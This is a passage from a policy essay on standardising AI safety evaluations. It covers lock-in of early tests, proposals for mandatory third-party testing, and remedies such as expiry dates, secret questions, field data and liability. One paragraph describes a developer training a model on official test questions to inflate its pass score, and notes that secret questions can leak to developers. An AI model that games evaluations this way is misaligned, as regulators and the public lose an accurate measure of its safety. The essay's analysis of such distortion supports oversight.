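Those who would wait to standardize safety evaluations can point to the poor quality of current tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The two biology trials with novices reached very different results, and a token limit based on the 2025 hacking exercises would already be too low for newer models. David thought competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", and a government could make the same mistake through legislation.

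A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose today's test is worth 6 a year to the public and a future one will be worth 10. Over ten years, the options compare as follows, where *K* is the cost of replacing the first test:

| A better test arrives after | Wait for it | Adopt today's test and keep it | Adopt today's test, then replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80 | 60 | 92 − *K* |
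| 5 years | 50 | 60 | 80 − *K* |

When the better test is two years away, adopting today's test is the best choice only if replacing it costs less than 12. When it is five years away, adopting today's test beats waiting even if nobody ever replaces it. The decision therefore depends on how soon the science will improve and how much it would cost a regulator to switch, as well as on how immature the science is now.

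The calculation assumes that today's test does some good. A misleading test could be worse than no test if people relied on it, as builders did on Class 0 for cladding. A sensible compromise is to standardise first what companies must report, such as the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools and the grader's instructions. Regulators could then compare results much better without committing to particular tasks or pass marks, which are likely to become outdated sooner.

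### Who would define the mandatory tests?

In the United States, several proposals would make outside testing compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the most prominent in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for new legislation. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary, the tests would cover risks from biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as risks to national security. The government could also block a model's release or training.

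This list names dangers but doesn't define how to measure them, and neither does Anthropic's more detailed June framework. Under that framework, developers would run their own evaluations and write a risk report, and an independent evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the report. The developer's measurement definition would therefore be the starting point, and an evaluator who disagreed with it would have to argue against it.

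Anthropic also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. This would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it could increase the pressure for a standard test. If one evaluator allowed ten attempts at a hacking task and another allowed fifty, a company could fail because of which evaluator it was assigned, and it would reasonably demand that both use the same number. If the agency then set that number, it would be writing a measurement definition, even if it called the document a licensing rule.

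The problem remains even when a law sets a precise-looking threshold. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), a bill that Anthropic drafted would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Safety evaluations don't measure dollars or deaths, so someone would have to decide how many solved hacking exercises amount to an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack, and that decision would matter more than the $1 billion figure.

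Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government power to block models. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects the state of risk assessment to make contested judgement calls unavoidable. If he is right, a standard could make those judgements more consistent but could not replace them.

Another candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require a CAISI evaluation before a model is released. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The deadline could determine the evaluation method, because a short one would favour quick software tests over an eight-week laboratory trial. The institute also suggests that, with only about five leading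 developers, a government-run assessment might be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

A state may act before Congress does. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The requirement is part of an economic development bill, but the state House's version omits it, and it will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027. State decisions can have wide effects, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

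The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This would be most likely if passing the assessment protected companies from lawsuits.

### Remedies

One remedy for lock-in is to cite a dated edition of a test and give the citation an expiry date. This shifts the burden of argument from those who want to replace the test to those who want to keep it. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper gives another reason to set the date early, because announcing a new technology in advance can persuade users to wait for it instead of investing in the old one.

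An expiry date only works if the regulator keeps to it, and the Commission's last-minute proposal to delay the plug-in hybrid correction shows how easily a scheduled change can slip. It also needs a fallback, which was missing when the General Court annulled the vacuum cleaner label. If an AI safety test expires without a successor, the law could require companies to give the regulator other evidence that their systems are safe. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the next test.

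Rotating or secret questions reduce distortion but do little about lock-in. Suppose a model responds safely to 80 percent of new harmful requests, and its developer has trained it to respond safely to half of the official questions. Its score would be

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

which is enough to pass a 90 percent test like China's. Fresh questions would reveal the true 80 percent. Secrecy has a price, however, because outsiders can't criticise questions they can't read, and in the EU it could conflict with the rulings on public access to standards. A regulator could publish the method and release old questions once it stops using them. Even secret questions can leak if evaluators send them to a model running on the developer's own computers, where the developer can record them.

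Comparing test results with field data deals with both problems, because it shows when a test has gone wrong and gives critics evidence for replacing it. For cars, the field data came from fuel meters. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's framework is a duty to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. But the framework would exempt these reports from public records laws, so independent researchers could not compare them with test results, as the ICCT did with drivers' fuel records, unless the agency published usable data. Field data also work better for frequent harms, such as fraud or leaks of private information, than for a biological attack that may have no precedent.

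The fourth remedy is to keep companies responsible for the outcome even after they pass the test. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not alone protect companies from liability. Anthropic's framework likewise says that compliance should not create a presumption against liability. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, liability gives a company a reason to work on dangers the test doesn't cover. The ruling in *James Elliott* left the same kind of liability in place for suppliers of building stone.

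Amodei and Mowshowitz both reject relying on liability alone. A company with $100 billion in assets can't pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so it has too little financial reason to prevent one. The official test could also regain much of its influence in court. Amodei would hold companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and a company that had passed the government's test would cite the result as evidence of care. Lawmakers could tell courts not to treat a pass as sufficient proof, but judges and juries would still need some way to decide how much testing was reasonable.
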